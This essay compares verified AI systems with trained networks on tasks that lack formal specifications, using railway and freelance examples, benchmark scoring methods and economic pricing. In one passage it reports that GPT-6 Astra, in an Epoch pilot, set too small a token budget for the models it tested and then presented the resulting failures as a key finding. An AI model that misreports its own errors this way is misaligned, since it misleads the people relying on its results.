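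A denominator close to zero can cause similar problems. Amadini and colleagues examine a score that divides a method's improvement over the best single solver by the largest improvement possible. On one of 15 problem sets, the best single solver was almost perfect, so the largest possible improvement was close to zero. A method that solved more than 90% of that set scored −19.2 on it. Its total over all 15 sets was −18.1, but would have been 1.0 without that set.

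### The same rule in reverse

Some buyers need a guarantee that an answer is correct. In the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition, every solver has to supply its answer with a certificate that a separate program can check. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* also disqualify a solver for a single wrong answer or wrong certificate. A trained network that was always right but supplied no certificates would earn nothing in this track. It could enter the experimental track, but would receive an award only if it outperformed one of the main track's top three.

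This requirement can change which solver wins, as it did in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition. Among solvers that produce proofs for optimisation problems, the leader gave 319 answers, one more than the runner-up. When the organisers counted only certified answers, the leader dropped to 308 and the runner-up won with 317.

Safety regulation is less absolute. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, wants to allow useful AI, but warns that learned behaviour may be hard to specify fully in requirements and that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a 2010 standard for safety-related software lists AI as "not recommended" at every safety level above the lowest. That is weaker than a ban, but a manufacturer that can't justify using a network gets no value from the network's good test results.

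On tasks that require a guarantee, the verified system has a positive score and the unproved network scores zero. If the network's lead in conversation counts as infinite, the verified system's lead here should too. Over one task of each kind, the average ratio of the network's score to the verified system's is infinite, and so is the average of the inverse ratio, so by this measure each system is infinitely better than the other.

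Deciding which failure matters more requires knowing the share of work, by value, that each kind of system can attempt. An infinite average doesn't measure this, because an infinite gap on one task in a million produces the same average as an infinite gap on half of all tasks. I think far more people want conversation than want proofs, which is a reason to give the first infinity more weight, but one buyer of a proof for a flight controller may pay more than thousands of people pay for a chatbot.

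## The case for leaving open-ended tasks out

Leaving open-ended tasks out of the comparison removes the infinities on both sides. An evaluator can give a sorting program and a chatbot the same thousand lists to sort, and the difference between their scores is finite. The comparison omits the letter to the bereaved customer for both systems, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent a score for a program that can't write letters.

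The best reason to leave open-ended tasks out is that buyers choose systems for particular jobs. An airline that needs a flight controller doesn't care how well it writes condolence letters, and averaging in a score for letters would obscure the score that matters. Guarantees also matter most in safety-critical jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already face exceptionally rigorous certification, and argue that equally critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict.

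They doubt that testing alone can meet such standards. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without its test driver intervening, but that record becomes less informative if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Theory can add to testing, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

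### Which safety-critical jobs have a formal specification

A comparison limited to formally specified tasks leaves out much safety-critical work, because much of that work has no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight possible applications of guaranteed safe AI, some feasible soon and others very ambitious, and give the specifications in English. The last column below is an assessment of how much of each specification a machine could check.

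| Application | What the specification requires | How formal it is |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | The new program is equivalent to the old one and lacks listed kinds of security flaw | Formal in simple cases |
| Self-driving cars | The car obeys a ranked set of mathematical rules in specified scenarios | Formal once someone has written the rules |
| Household robots | The robot cleans, tidies and fetches, adapts to each person's needs and harms nobody | Informal |
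| Medical diagnosis | The system diagnoses precisely, explains causes and recommends effective treatment | Informal |
| Managing a computing centre | The system allocates capacity efficiently, obeys legal caps and resists break-ins | Partly formal: a cap is a number |
| Replacing old software | The new version does what the old one was meant to do, without bugs | Formal only after someone settles what it was meant to do |
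| Screening DNA orders | The system rejects dangerous sequences and accepts beneficial ones | Partly formal, if experts supply a list |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate stays stable and the ecosystem healthy | Mostly informal |

Code translation is the clearest case. Researchers have already solved simple versions, such as translating small programs that compute a result and change nothing else. Larger programs are harder because the original and the translation may have very different structures, and the available specification may be incomplete.

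Writing rules for a car is harder, but the result can be just as exact. Some rules outrank others, so the car could leave its lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The proposal also includes monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions its designers modelled. If it isn't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

Replacing old software differs from translating it because the new program should do what the programmers intended, even where the old code doesn't. In the proposal, an AI infers the intention from the code and works out the specification with the people who use the software. If the AI mistakes a bug for a feature, the specification will include the bug, and the new program will have the same bug and a proof that it meets the specification.

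Even "tidy the living room" has no formal definition for a household robot. A half-finished jigsaw on the table may be clutter, or it may be the thing its owner most wants left alone. Medical diagnosis is the most awkward case for leaving such tasks out, because it is safety-critical but only informally specified. Excluding every task without a formal specification would omit some of the work where mistakes do the most harm.

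A defender of leaving out open-ended tasks could split them up and keep the parts that have exact conditions. For example, a diagnosis system might be required never to recommend more than the maximum dose listed for a drug. A trained network and a set of written rules can both be scored on this condition. But it is only a partial specification, so a system could get a perfect score while recommending the wrong drug every time.

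### Readable models and recorded outcomes

Some high-stakes decisions allow a fair comparison between an analysable system and a trained network without any proof, because people can eventually check the predictions against records. For example, a hospital might use a table of patients' ages, blood pressures and previous admissions to predict which patients will return within 30 days. An analysable system could add two points for being over 75 and three for a recent admission, then flag everyone with four points or more. The hospital can run this system and a trained network on the same past patients' data and count each one's errors.

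In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start. Developers commonly keep an opaque model and add a method for explaining its decisions, which Rudin thinks is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. An explanation produced afterwards may not match what the model computed. The hospital's scoring system avoids this problem because it computes its result directly from the points. Rudin gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models could replace opaque ones.

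The competitiveness objection is weak wherever a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one. If the points system and the network make the same number of errors on the hospital's patients, the hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the points system, which its doctors can read. Leaving open-ended tasks out is reasonable here because the hospital needs predictions and has no use for conversation.

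Such a tie is still limited evidence. The points system can be analysed but hasn't been verified, and its record on past patients doesn't guarantee its performance on future ones. The recorded outcome can also be a proxy. In criminal justice, for example, records of later arrests omit crimes the police never discovered. And the bank couldn't use a tie on tables of patient data to judge which system writes better letters.

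### Scores that are missing for a reason

Leaving open-ended tasks out becomes a problem when people treat the result on specified tasks as a measure of the whole gap. Suppose half of a company's tasks have formal specifications and half are open-ended. A verified system scores 90 out of 100 on the specified half, and a trained network scores 80. On the open-ended half, people rate the verified system's work 20 and the network's 80.

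| | Verified system | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specified tasks | 90 | 80 |
| Open-ended tasks | 20 | 80 |
| Average with open-ended tasks left out | 90 | 80 |
| Average over all tasks | 55 | 80 |

The verified system trails by 25 points when the open-ended tasks are included and leads by 10 when they are left out. It benefits from the omission because it does worst on those tasks.

Missing scores do little harm when they are missing by chance. If a computer fault erased a random tenth of the company's results, the average of the rest would usually be close to the true average. But if scores are missing for a reason related to how high they would have been, the average is biased, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help. A million more sorting tasks would measure very precisely how well both systems sort, but not how well they do the tasks that were left out.

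### Ranking systems when some scores are missing

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a way to keep a task in a comparison even when some systems have no score on it. In natural language processing, a score may be missing because the system is private, the data is confidential or the test costs too much to run. Researchers had usually discarded the incomplete data or averaged the available scores.

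Averaging the available scores can produce a misleading ranking when others are missing, as an example based on the multilingual benchmark XTREME shows. Himmi and colleagues took ten systems and four groups of tasks, with 18 of the 40 scores missing. M7 had only one score, 92.6 on sentence retrieval, where scores tend to be high. M0 had scored 93.7 on the same task, but lower scores on two harder ones brought its average down to 86.8. Averaging therefore put M7 first, although M0 had beaten it on the only task they shared. Dropping every task with a missing score would have left no tasks to compare, because one of the ten systems had no scores at all.

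Their own method uses rankings instead of averages. If A beats B on a task and C has no score, three complete rankings are compatible with the result: C first, C between the other two, and C last. The method gives all three equal weight. For each pair of systems, it then records the proportion of compatible rankings in which one is above the other:

- If both systems have scores, the better one gets 1 and the other gets 0.
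- If neither has a score, each gets 0.5.
- If only one has a score, the proportion depends on how well that system did. An unscored system is above the one in place r, out of k scored systems, in r/(k + 1) of the compatible rankings.

These proportions form a table called a pairwise matrix. Suppose a large trained network writes a better letter than a small one, and a verified system has no score. The matrix for that task is:

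| | Above the large network | Above the small network | Above the verified system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | – | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Small network | 0 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Verified system | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1 |

The last step is a Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival ranked below it. Here the systems can also earn fractions of a point. The method adds the matrices for all the tasks and ranks the systems by their totals. In the XTREME example, M0 ranks first and M7 fifth.

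To test the method, Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from real benchmarks and checked how closely the new ranking matched the one from the complete data. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when unrelated. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method improved the match by more than 10 points compared with averaging. This is good evidence for benchmarks where scores are missing because of cost or confidentiality, which often have little to do with how well a system would have done.

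When a verified system has no score for writing a letter, the method treats it as equally likely to have come first, second or third, and so gives it one point, the same as for a certain second place. But the score is missing because of the kind of system it is, and a program built around a few provable properties is much more likely to write the worst of the three letters than the best.

This can change the winner. Suppose the three systems compete on three specified tasks and three open-ended ones. The verified system wins all the specified tasks, with the large network second. On the open-ended tasks, the large network beats the small one. The totals depend on what happens to the verified system's missing scores:

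| | Scores missing, using the method | Verified system placed last on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verified system | 9 | 6 |
| Large network | 8 | 9 |
| Small network | 1 | 3 |

If the verified system would have come last on every open-ended task, the large network should lead once there are two such tasks alongside the three specified ones. With the scores missing, the method doesn't put the large network ahead until there are five open-ended tasks. This is still better than leaving those tasks out, which would keep the verified system first however many there were.

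Himmi and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but these don't correct the bias. If two systems have been compared z times, the interval extends √(−ln δ / 2z) on either side of the observed proportion of wins, where a smaller δ means more confidence. Suppose the verified system beats the network on 90% of 500 lists. With δ at 0.01, the interval runs from about 83% to 97%. This interval measures only the uncertainty about sorting, and it would be just as narrow if the verified system lost every comparison of letters.

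### The 22 missing freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects on which people judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model in 2026. The model's first published success rate, 16.1%, excluded the other 22 projects. If it had failed all of those, its rate would have been 14.6%.

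Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, was still giving the figure as 16.1% on 6 July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, as does the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The number of successes behind each figure follows from the percentages:

| Treatment of the 22 missing projects | Successes / projects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
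| Left out | 35 / 218 | 16.1% |
| All counted as failures | 35 / 240 | 14.6% |
| Three successes and 19 failures | 38 / 240 | 15.8% |
| All counted as successes | 57 / 240 | 23.8% |

The later figure probably covers all 240 projects, because 38 successes out of 240 rounds to 15.8%. This isn't conclusive, since 35 out of 222 also rounds to 15.8% and the leaderboard doesn't give a project count. Scale Labs says its official scores are based on 230 private projects, with the other ten made public, but no whole number of successes out of 230 rounds to 15.8%. The leaderboard's scores for two other models, 8.33% and 6.25%, also match 20 and 15 successes out of 240.

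If the later figure does cover everything, leaving out the missing projects raised the score by only about 0.2 percentage points. In general, the error from leaving tasks out is:

error = share of tasks missing × (success rate on scored tasks − success rate on missing tasks)

Both factors were small for Fable 5. The missing projects were 9.2% of the total, and the model would have succeeded on three of the 22, or 13.6%, which is close to its rate on the rest. One would expect similar rates if the interruption was unrelated to the projects' difficulty. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the Center for AI Safety as saying that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels.

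For the company in the earlier example, both factors are large. Half the tasks are missing, and the verified system averages 90 on the scored half and 20 on the other, so the error is 35 points.

Leaving out whole kinds of work could have distorted the freelance results in the same way. According to Scale Labs, earlier agents succeeded mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The best agent at the index's launch completed 2.5% of all the projects, and its rate would presumably have been much higher if evaluators had scored only those four kinds of work. The index keeps failures in the total. Its measure of cost savings treats the cost of a failed project as infinite but still includes the project in the average, as a saving of 0%.

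The index's projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. They exclude physical labour and anything that requires direct contact with clients, such as customer service or tutoring, so the bank's letter would not qualify. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, because a chatbot may well be better at customer service than at designing a ring in 3D. The same uncertainty applies to newer models with much higher scores. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), for example, reports a figure from Anthropic of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

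Anyone who leaves tasks out can at least publish how many, so that readers can work out the best and worst cases. For Fable 5, these were 23.8% and 14.6%, a range narrow enough to be useful. But if a verified system succeeds on 90% of specified tasks, and those make up a tenth of all the work, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

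## The case for measuring the share of valuable work

Most of that range disappears once an evaluator asks whether the verified system can attempt the missing tasks. If it can't attempt any of them, it completes none of them, and its overall success rate is 9%. Coverage depends only on what a system can attempt:

coverage = total value of the tasks the system can attempt / total value of all the tasks

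If a verified system can attempt 30% of the work by value and a trained network can attempt all of it, the network's coverage is 3.33 times as large. The ratio is finite as long as the verified system can attempt some of the work, and the total still includes the tasks it can't attempt.

A system may attempt a task and do it badly, so evaluators also need a measure of success. Value completed multiplies the value of each task, v, by the share of attempts that succeed, p, and adds up the results:

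value completed = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

If a system can't attempt a task, p is zero because the system produces nothing. If a system writes letters without proof of their quality, p is the success rate of those letters.

These measures are attractive mainly because they address the competitiveness objection directly. A developer considering a safer kind of AI wants to know how much of the product's value would be lost, and AI companies already track something similar. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduces GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects and defines "dollars earned" as the combined price of the projects that an AI agent completes successfully. This is value completed, with p equal to 1 or 0 for each project.

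### Putting a value on each task

The freelance index values each project at the price of the professional's work. The median project cost $200, but some cost more than $10,000, over fifty times as much. A single success on one of these could therefore make an agent's dollars earned jump.

Many tasks have no invoice because employees do them as part of a job. For these, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the time a task takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. This is a reasonable estimate of what an employer pays, but it can be far below what the employer stands to lose. A ten-minute safety check costs ten minutes' wages even if a mistake would derail a train. Value completed counts a failed check as zero, when its true value may be far below zero. An evaluator could fix this by subtracting the damage that failures are expected to cause.

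Both tests use the price people charge for the work, not the price of having machines do it. If the tests used current spending instead, and trained networks made conversation so cheap that companies spent almost nothing on it, conversation would have almost no weight. The coverage of verified systems would then rise even though they had gained no new abilities.

### A railway with four kinds of work

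A hypothetical railway company shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its signalling checks and scheduling have formal specifications, while its customer conversations and report writing don't. The scores are success rates.

| Task | Value | Verified system | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling checks | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Scheduling | 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Customer conversation | 40 | none | 0.70 |
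| Report writing | 30 | none | 0.60 |

The network's score divided by the verified system's is 1 for signalling and 1.125 for scheduling. If the missing scores count as zero, the other two ratios are infinite, and so is the average. If the evaluator leaves out those two tasks, the network's value-weighted success rate is (9.5 + 18) / 30, or 0.917, and the verified system's is (9.5 + 16) / 30, or 0.85.

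The network's total for value completed is 9.5 + 18 + 28 + 18 = 73.5, and the verified system's is 25.5. Suppose the railway extends the verified system with written rules that answer customers and fill in report templates, with no proof that the results are good. People judge 10% of the conversations and 5% of the reports good enough to use, which adds 4 + 1.5 and raises the verified system's total to 31.

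| Rule | Trained network | Verified system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing scores as zero and average the ratios | – | – | Infinite |
| Leave out the open-ended tasks | 0.917 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Coverage | 100 | 30 | 3.33 |
| Value completed | 73.5 | 25.5 | 2.88 |
| Value completed, with people judging the written rules | 73.5 | 31 | 2.37 |

Measured by the value of completed work, the railway would lose about 65% of what it gets from the network if it switched to the original verified system. A manager can weigh that loss against the benefit of a proof. An infinite loss would rule out the switch whatever the benefit, and a ratio of 1.08 would make the loss look negligible.

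The ratio for value completed is lower than the ratio for coverage because the network fails more often on open-ended work. By value, it succeeds on 73.5% of what it attempts, while the verified system succeeds on 85%. Coverage also limits how far the verified system can catch up by improving at its existing tasks. Even if it became perfect at signalling and scheduling, it would complete only 30, and the ratio would still be 2.45.

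### How economists price missing goods

Economists have a similar problem when they compare the cost of living in two years and a product was sold in only one of them, because it has no price in the other. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the usual solution to John Hicks, who proposed it in 1940. For the year without the product, he used the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, now called the reservation price. The fall from the reservation price to the actual price then shows how much buyers gained when the product arrived.

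*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applied this method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills introduced in 1989. Hausman estimated that demand for the cereal would have fallen to zero at about twice its actual price. Buyers gained substantially even though shops already sold similar cereals. He also estimated that ignoring new brands could make the official price index for cereal about 25% too high, or about 20% after allowing for a company's ability to charge more for its older brands when it has a new one.

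The most the railway would pay for machine conversation is roughly what staff would charge to do the same work, just as the bank's loss without a chatbot was roughly the cost of its staff. The gap is therefore finite wherever people can do the work.

The gain from a new product can also be finite even if its reservation price is infinite. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, showed how to add new products to a price index when buyers want some of every product at any price. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily other goods replace the missing ones. If one product becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, people buy about s% less of it relative to the other.

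When s is above 1, purchases fall quickly enough at high prices that the total gain is finite. Feenstra (2009), in *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition*, notes that every good is essential when s is between 0 and 1. A buyer who lacks one good gets no benefit from the others, so the gain from adding it is infinite.

In this model, the benefit that a buyer gets per dollar is a sum with one term for each good, raised to the power 1/(s − 1). Each term is proportional to the share of spending on that good. Removing some goods removes their share of the sum, so the cost of getting the same benefit rises by this factor:

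correction = (1 / share of spending on the goods that remain)^(1/(s − 1))

For example, Diewert and Feenstra consider a new product that accounts for 10% of spending. The other products account for 90%, so if s is 2, the correction is 1/0.9 and having the product is worth 11.1% of spending. If s is 10, other products replace it easily and it is worth only 1.18%.

### How easily other work replaces the missing work

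These economists studied groceries and imports, and none of them proposed the correction as a way to compare AI systems. Applying it to the railway is only an illustration that depends on several assumptions. The values in the table must match what the railway spends on each kind of work when all four are available, and the railway must divide its spending in the way that benefits it most. Substituting one kind of work for another must be equally easy for every pair. The railway must also have no staff who can do the missing work.

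The verified system can attempt 30% of the work by value, so the correction is (1/0.3)^(1/(s − 1)). The third column shows this correction multiplied by 1.08, the network's lead on the two tasks that both systems can do.

| s | Correction for the missing work | Correction × lead on shared tasks | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Count the gap as infinite |
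| 1.5 | 11.1 | 12.0 | |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.59 | Coverage |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.61 | |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.23 | |
| Very large | Close to 1 | Close to 1.08 | Leave out the open-ended tasks |

The three rules therefore correspond to different views of how replaceable the missing work is. Counting the gap as infinite makes sense if every kind of work is essential. Leaving out the open-ended tasks makes sense if the railway could do more scheduling instead of talking to its customers and be almost as well off. Coverage makes sense between these extremes, when s is 2. The power in the formula is then 1, so the benefit per dollar is a plain sum, and losing 70% of it leaves 30%.

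This is a useful way to see what people disagree about, but I wouldn't trust the number it produces. The correction falls from 11.1 to 1.49 as s rises from 1.5 to 4, and either value seems possible for the railway. A single s is also unrealistic, because a printed timetable can replace many conversations about train times but nothing on the list can replace a signalling check.

Even for groceries, with good records of prices and sales, the answer depends heavily on the model. Diewert and Feenstra used 39 months of data on frozen orange juice from one shop near Chicago, and found that the gains from new varieties were about six times as large under the formula above as under a more flexible model of what buyers want. They warn that the formula may overstate the benefits of new products, partly because an infinite reservation price seems too high. The railway's missing work is also 70% of the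 total, a far larger share than a new brand of juice would have.

### Attempts that fail

The most obvious objection to coverage is that it counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. When the railway adds written rules for conversation and reports, the system's coverage rises from 30% to 100%, which closes the coverage gap, but the value completed rises by only 5.5. A program that answered every customer with "Thank you for your message" would arguably raise coverage just as much.

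Coverage also would not have shown the recent progress on freelance work. AI agents could attempt the projects in the Remote Labor Index from the start, so their coverage would have stayed at about 100% while the best success rate rose from 2.5% to the 41.3% that Hinchcliffe reports.

Value completed avoids this problem, but only if p is the share of outputs that somebody would accept. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised each of their outputs if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about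 the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models and four others also failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees.

For the railway, a network that handles 70 out of 100 conversations properly is very different from one that meets 70% of the requirements in every conversation. If the 0.70 and 0.60 in the table were average shares of requirements met, and the railway could use none of the results, the network would complete only 27.5. The ratio to the verified system's 25.5 would be 1.08, the same as if the evaluator had left those tasks out.

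Progress can also be sudden when only acceptable work counts. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

Someone also has to find the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse a procedure in which an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task themselves if no attempt is good enough. In the cases they study, this can save time and money compared with an expert working alone, but the saving has to cover the cost of the reviews. A machine can check the railway's schedules against their specification at little cost, whereas people have to read the conversations and reports. If reading them costs 20% of their value, the network's total falls from 73.5 to 59.5, which reduces it from 2.88 to 2.33 times the verified system's total.

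### Where one task ends and another begins

Weighting tasks by value removes one simple way to distort the result. If the railway counted tasks equally, the verified system's coverage would be two tasks out of four. Splitting scheduling into weekday and weekend scheduling would raise that to three out of five without changing the work. With weighting, the weights of the two new tasks still add up to 20, and coverage stays at 30%.

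Coverage does change if the new boundary separates work that the verified system can do from work that it can't. Suppose 15 of the 40 points for customer conversation come from telling people when their train leaves. A program could look this up, and an engineer could prove that its answers always match the timetable. Listing this as a separate task raises the verified system's coverage to 45% and lowers the ratio to 2.22. If the railway instead combines scheduling and conversation into one task, "handling disruption", the verified system can attempt only signalling checks, and the ratio rises to 10 even though the railway's work is the same.

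Economists face a similar problem when they measure the gains from new imports, because they have to decide what counts as a separate product. Mohler (2008), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, found that the gains to the United States from 1990 to 2006 ranged from 0.4% to 4.4% of GDP, depending on the specification.

Task boundaries may also shift in response to the technology. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. Smaller jobs allow more specialisation but require more coordination. AI can take over a chain of neighbouring steps, and in the model it isn't always best to assign each step by comparative advantage. The railway might use one neural network both to change the timetable and to explain the changes to passengers, in which case a verified system would lose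 the timetable work even if it were better at it.

An evaluator can limit these problems by fixing the list of tasks before testing and publishing results for both a finer and a coarser list. For the railway, the results would range from 2.22 to 10. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than quoting 3.33 alone.

### Jobs that need every part

Value completed adds up the tasks as if the railway could use each one without the others, which is often not true of real jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents (a test of banking, consulting and law tasks). They concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs. People would still have to plan the work, delegate it and check the results.

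That caveat matters more as scores rise. The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% at the time of their February 2026 review. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Mercor has updated the test since that review.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the product however well the others are done, as a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. They argue that when tasks depend on one another, measures that add them up will overstate how many workers AI displaces, and that what matters is where the bottlenecks are. Value completed is also a sum over tasks, so it has the same weakness.

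If the scores in the railway's table are qualities that multiply, the network achieves 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.36. The verified system achieves zero because two of its factors are zero, so the gap is again infinite, as expected when every part of the work is essential. With the written rules, the verified system's product is 0.0038 and the ratio is about 95, compared with 2.37 for value completed.

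The result is very different if people can do the missing parts. Suppose the railway's staff handle conversation and reports with a quality of 0.9 each. Together with the verified system, they achieve 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.62, which is well above the network working alone. If the network does the signalling checks and scheduling instead, the same staff achieve 0.69, only 1.125 times as much. Gans and Goldfarb add that automating some tasks gives workers more time for the rest, which may further improve the staff's work. But the railway still has to pay people for the 70% of its work that the verified system can't do.

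## The case for letting people judge both kinds of system

In the railway example, somebody had to decide that the network handled 70% of conversations well enough and the written rules only 10%. There was no formal specification to check the replies against, so the railway's staff would have to read them and pick out the ones they were willing to send.

The strongest argument for letting people judge both kinds of system is that a judge needs to see only the reply, whether it came from a template, ten thousand written rules or a trained network. Judges can score all three on the same scale, so the capability gap on conversation is the difference between two systems' scores. Nobody has to invent a penalty for a missing score or drop the task from the comparison.

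For open-ended work, people's judgments are also more likely than most proxies to measure the right thing. Whether a letter to a bereaved customer is considerate depends on how people take it. The judges are usually strangers rather than the customer herself, but their reactions are a much better guide to hers than a word count is.

Researchers have already run tests like this on trained networks and largely hand-written programs together. In 2020, one analysable system received a score for conversation.

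### Two questions about every reply

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google compared several chatbots in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Their own chatbot, Meena, was a network with 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Meena is long obsolete, but the comparison is still useful because it included Mitsuku, a chatbot its developers had largely written by hand.

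A rater reads the conversation so far and answers up to two questions about the chatbot's latest reply:

1. Does it make sense? The answer is no if anything seems off, for example because the reply is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.
2. If it makes sense, is it specific to this conversation? If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that names a favourite player is.

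The score is the average of the two results:

score = (share of replies that make sense + share that are specific) / 2

The second question keeps chatbots from scoring well with vague answers. To show this risk, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They ran this bot and DialoGPT, a trained network, on a fixed set of 1,477 conversations, each one to three turns long.

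| Chatbot | Replies that make sense | Replies that are specific | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot with two stock replies | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

If raters had judged only whether replies made sense, the bot with two replies would have beaten the network. A ban on harmful advice has the same flaw, because the silent chatbot satisfies it. The flaw is much easier to fix with human raters. They can also be asked whether a reply is specific, and they already understand the word, so nobody has to define it for a machine.

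For the main comparison, people chatted with each system about whatever they liked. Each conversation lasted 14 to 28 turns, half of them the chatbot's, so 100 conversations gave at least 700 replies to rate.

| Participant | Score in free conversation |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, with a filter and other adjustments | 79% |
| Meena, without them | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |

Even people averaged only 86% across two measures, making sense and being specific. About 97% of what they said made sense, which implies that only about 75% of it was specific.

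Meena scored 79% and Mitsuku 56%, a finite gap of 23 percentage points on a task with no formal specification. Turning that gap into a ratio is risky. Dividing 79 by 56 gives 1.4, but the bot with two stock replies scored 35% on the fixed conversations, so a score of 35% may represent no useful conversation. If that bot would also score 35% in free conversation, Meena scored 44 points above it and Mitsuku 21, and the ratio is 2.1.

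The conditions also differed between systems. Crowd workers chatted with Meena and rated its replies themselves. For Mitsuku, company volunteers held the conversations through a public web app, and five independent raters then voted on each reply. Mitsuku sometimes sent a picture, which may have helped or hurt its score. The volunteers who supplied the human score knew they were talking to a person, while people who know they are talking to a chatbot sometimes say strange things to test it. These differences could account for some of the 23 points, but probably not most.

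Google's researchers were also evaluating their own chatbot, Meena, with two questions they had devised. But they chose the questions before testing any of the chatbots, and a separate check supports their choice. They asked raters whether each reply looked human, and the answers correlated closely with the two-question score across chatbots, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The score also rose as versions of Meena got better at predicting text.

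A more serious limitation for the bank is that asking only whether a letter makes sense and is specific leaves out a lot. The dreadful letter that wished Ms Okafor a great day is specific to her, so raters who also thought it made sense would give it full marks.

### Which one is the person?

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, instead asked judges to decide which of two conversation partners was a person. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had to decide after five minutes. This three-party design follows Alan Turing's original 1950 proposal. It is probably harder for the machine than a one-to-one chat, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person.

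Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games.

| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
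| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without it, the model got background information about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human.

ELIZA is a rule-based program from the 1960s that mostly picks out keywords and turns the user's statements into questions. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If the interrogators had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half of its games.

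ELIZA's score is hard to interpret as a measure of ability because GPT-4o did no better. GPT-4o could translate a contract or write a working program and ELIZA could do neither, but ELIZA won slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA either, among the students or the online participants.

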